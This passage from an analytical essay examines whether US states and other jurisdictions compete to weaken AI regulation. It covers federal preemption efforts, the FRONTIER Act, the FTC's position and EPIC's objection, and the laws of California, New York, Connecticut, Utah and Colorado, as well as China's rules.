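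The pair introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, in July. It would stop states from adding new duties for developers on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reports. After the Democrats won both chambers in November, Trahan proposed to override only weaker state laws and let stricter ones survive. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that she may go ahead without Obernolte and that her new version would add audits of AI systems that help build other AI systems.

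This change matters more than the length of any freeze because it would make the federal rule a minimum standard. A company that wants only one set of rules would gain little from a minimum, since it would still have to follow the strictest state's rules.

As of late November 2026, the US federal government had not passed a law that overrides state AI laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) lists what exists instead: an executive order, the White House's framework and a proposed statement from the Federal Trade Commission. The commission argues that federal law already overrides state laws that conflict with it, such as Colorado's. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a campaign group, replies that the commission has no power to decide this.

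The campaign to override state laws is evidence against a race among the states to have the weakest AI rules. If there were such a race, the White House wouldn't need to stop states from having strict rules. The trade group counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law. Many of those laws cover subjects such as deepfakes, so the count is a poor measure of how much states regulate frontier developers, but California's and New York's laws do cover those developers.

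### The states that tightened, and Colorado

California was among the first to regulate frontier developers even though it has more of them to lose than any other state, which is the opposite of what a simple race to the bottom would predict. But the law it chose in 2025 was much milder than the bill Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a year earlier, which would have required developers to take precautions against catastrophic harm. In his veto, Newsom mentioned that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, but his main objection was that the bill regulated models based on their size rather than how people used them.

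New York's retreat is also ambiguous. Hochul presented the rewritten law as a common benchmark with California, but companies had lobbied against the original. Matching another state's rules saves companies money and gives them less reason to move. It can also lead to what critics of competition fear most, which is that jurisdictions agree on rules mild enough for the companies to accept.

Connecticut passed a broad AI law in May 2026. Governor Ned Lamont signed it even though the trade group had asked him to veto it and warned of a fragmented regulatory environment. In Utah, Republican legislator Doug Fiefia withdrew a bill that would have required developers to publish safety protocols and report incidents, but he plans to reintroduce it. Keith (2026) reports in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* that Fiefia would leave catastrophic risks that cross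 state lines to the federal government and let states deal with fraud and children's safety. This is close to Oates's division between worldwide and local harm.

China has also kept adding rules. The South China Morning Post reported in July 2026 that new rules on chatbots that imitate people were about to take effect, in the same month as the EU's postponement. But China loosened its main generative AI rules before they took effect in 2023. The final version dropped the specific fines in the draft and exempted AI that companies don't offer to the public. It also said the government would give equal weight to development and security, so China probably loosened the rules partly to help Chinese developers.

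Colorado is the clearest case of a state that loosened its rules. Its 2024 law required companies to guard against discrimination when they used AI for decisions such as hiring. The state delayed the law before it took effect. On 14 May 2026, about two weeks after Connecticut's legislature passed its law, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement that relies mainly on giving people notice. EPIC said the new version removed "many important safety and testing requirements".

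Fear of losing business probably contributed to the change. When Polis signed the original law, he said he was worried about its effect on the state's technology industry and about states having different rules. But xAI and the Justice Department had also sued over the law, and companies had complained for two years that it was hard to follow. A company also can't avoid a rule on hiring in Colorado by moving its programmers to another state.

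The American laws that survived are a weak test of how jurisdictions would compete over regulation, because they burden developers so little. A company that has to publish a safety plan and report accidents has almost no reason to leave, so a state would gain little by repealing those requirements. A law that delayed every new model by six months would be a much harder test, but no American state has passed one.
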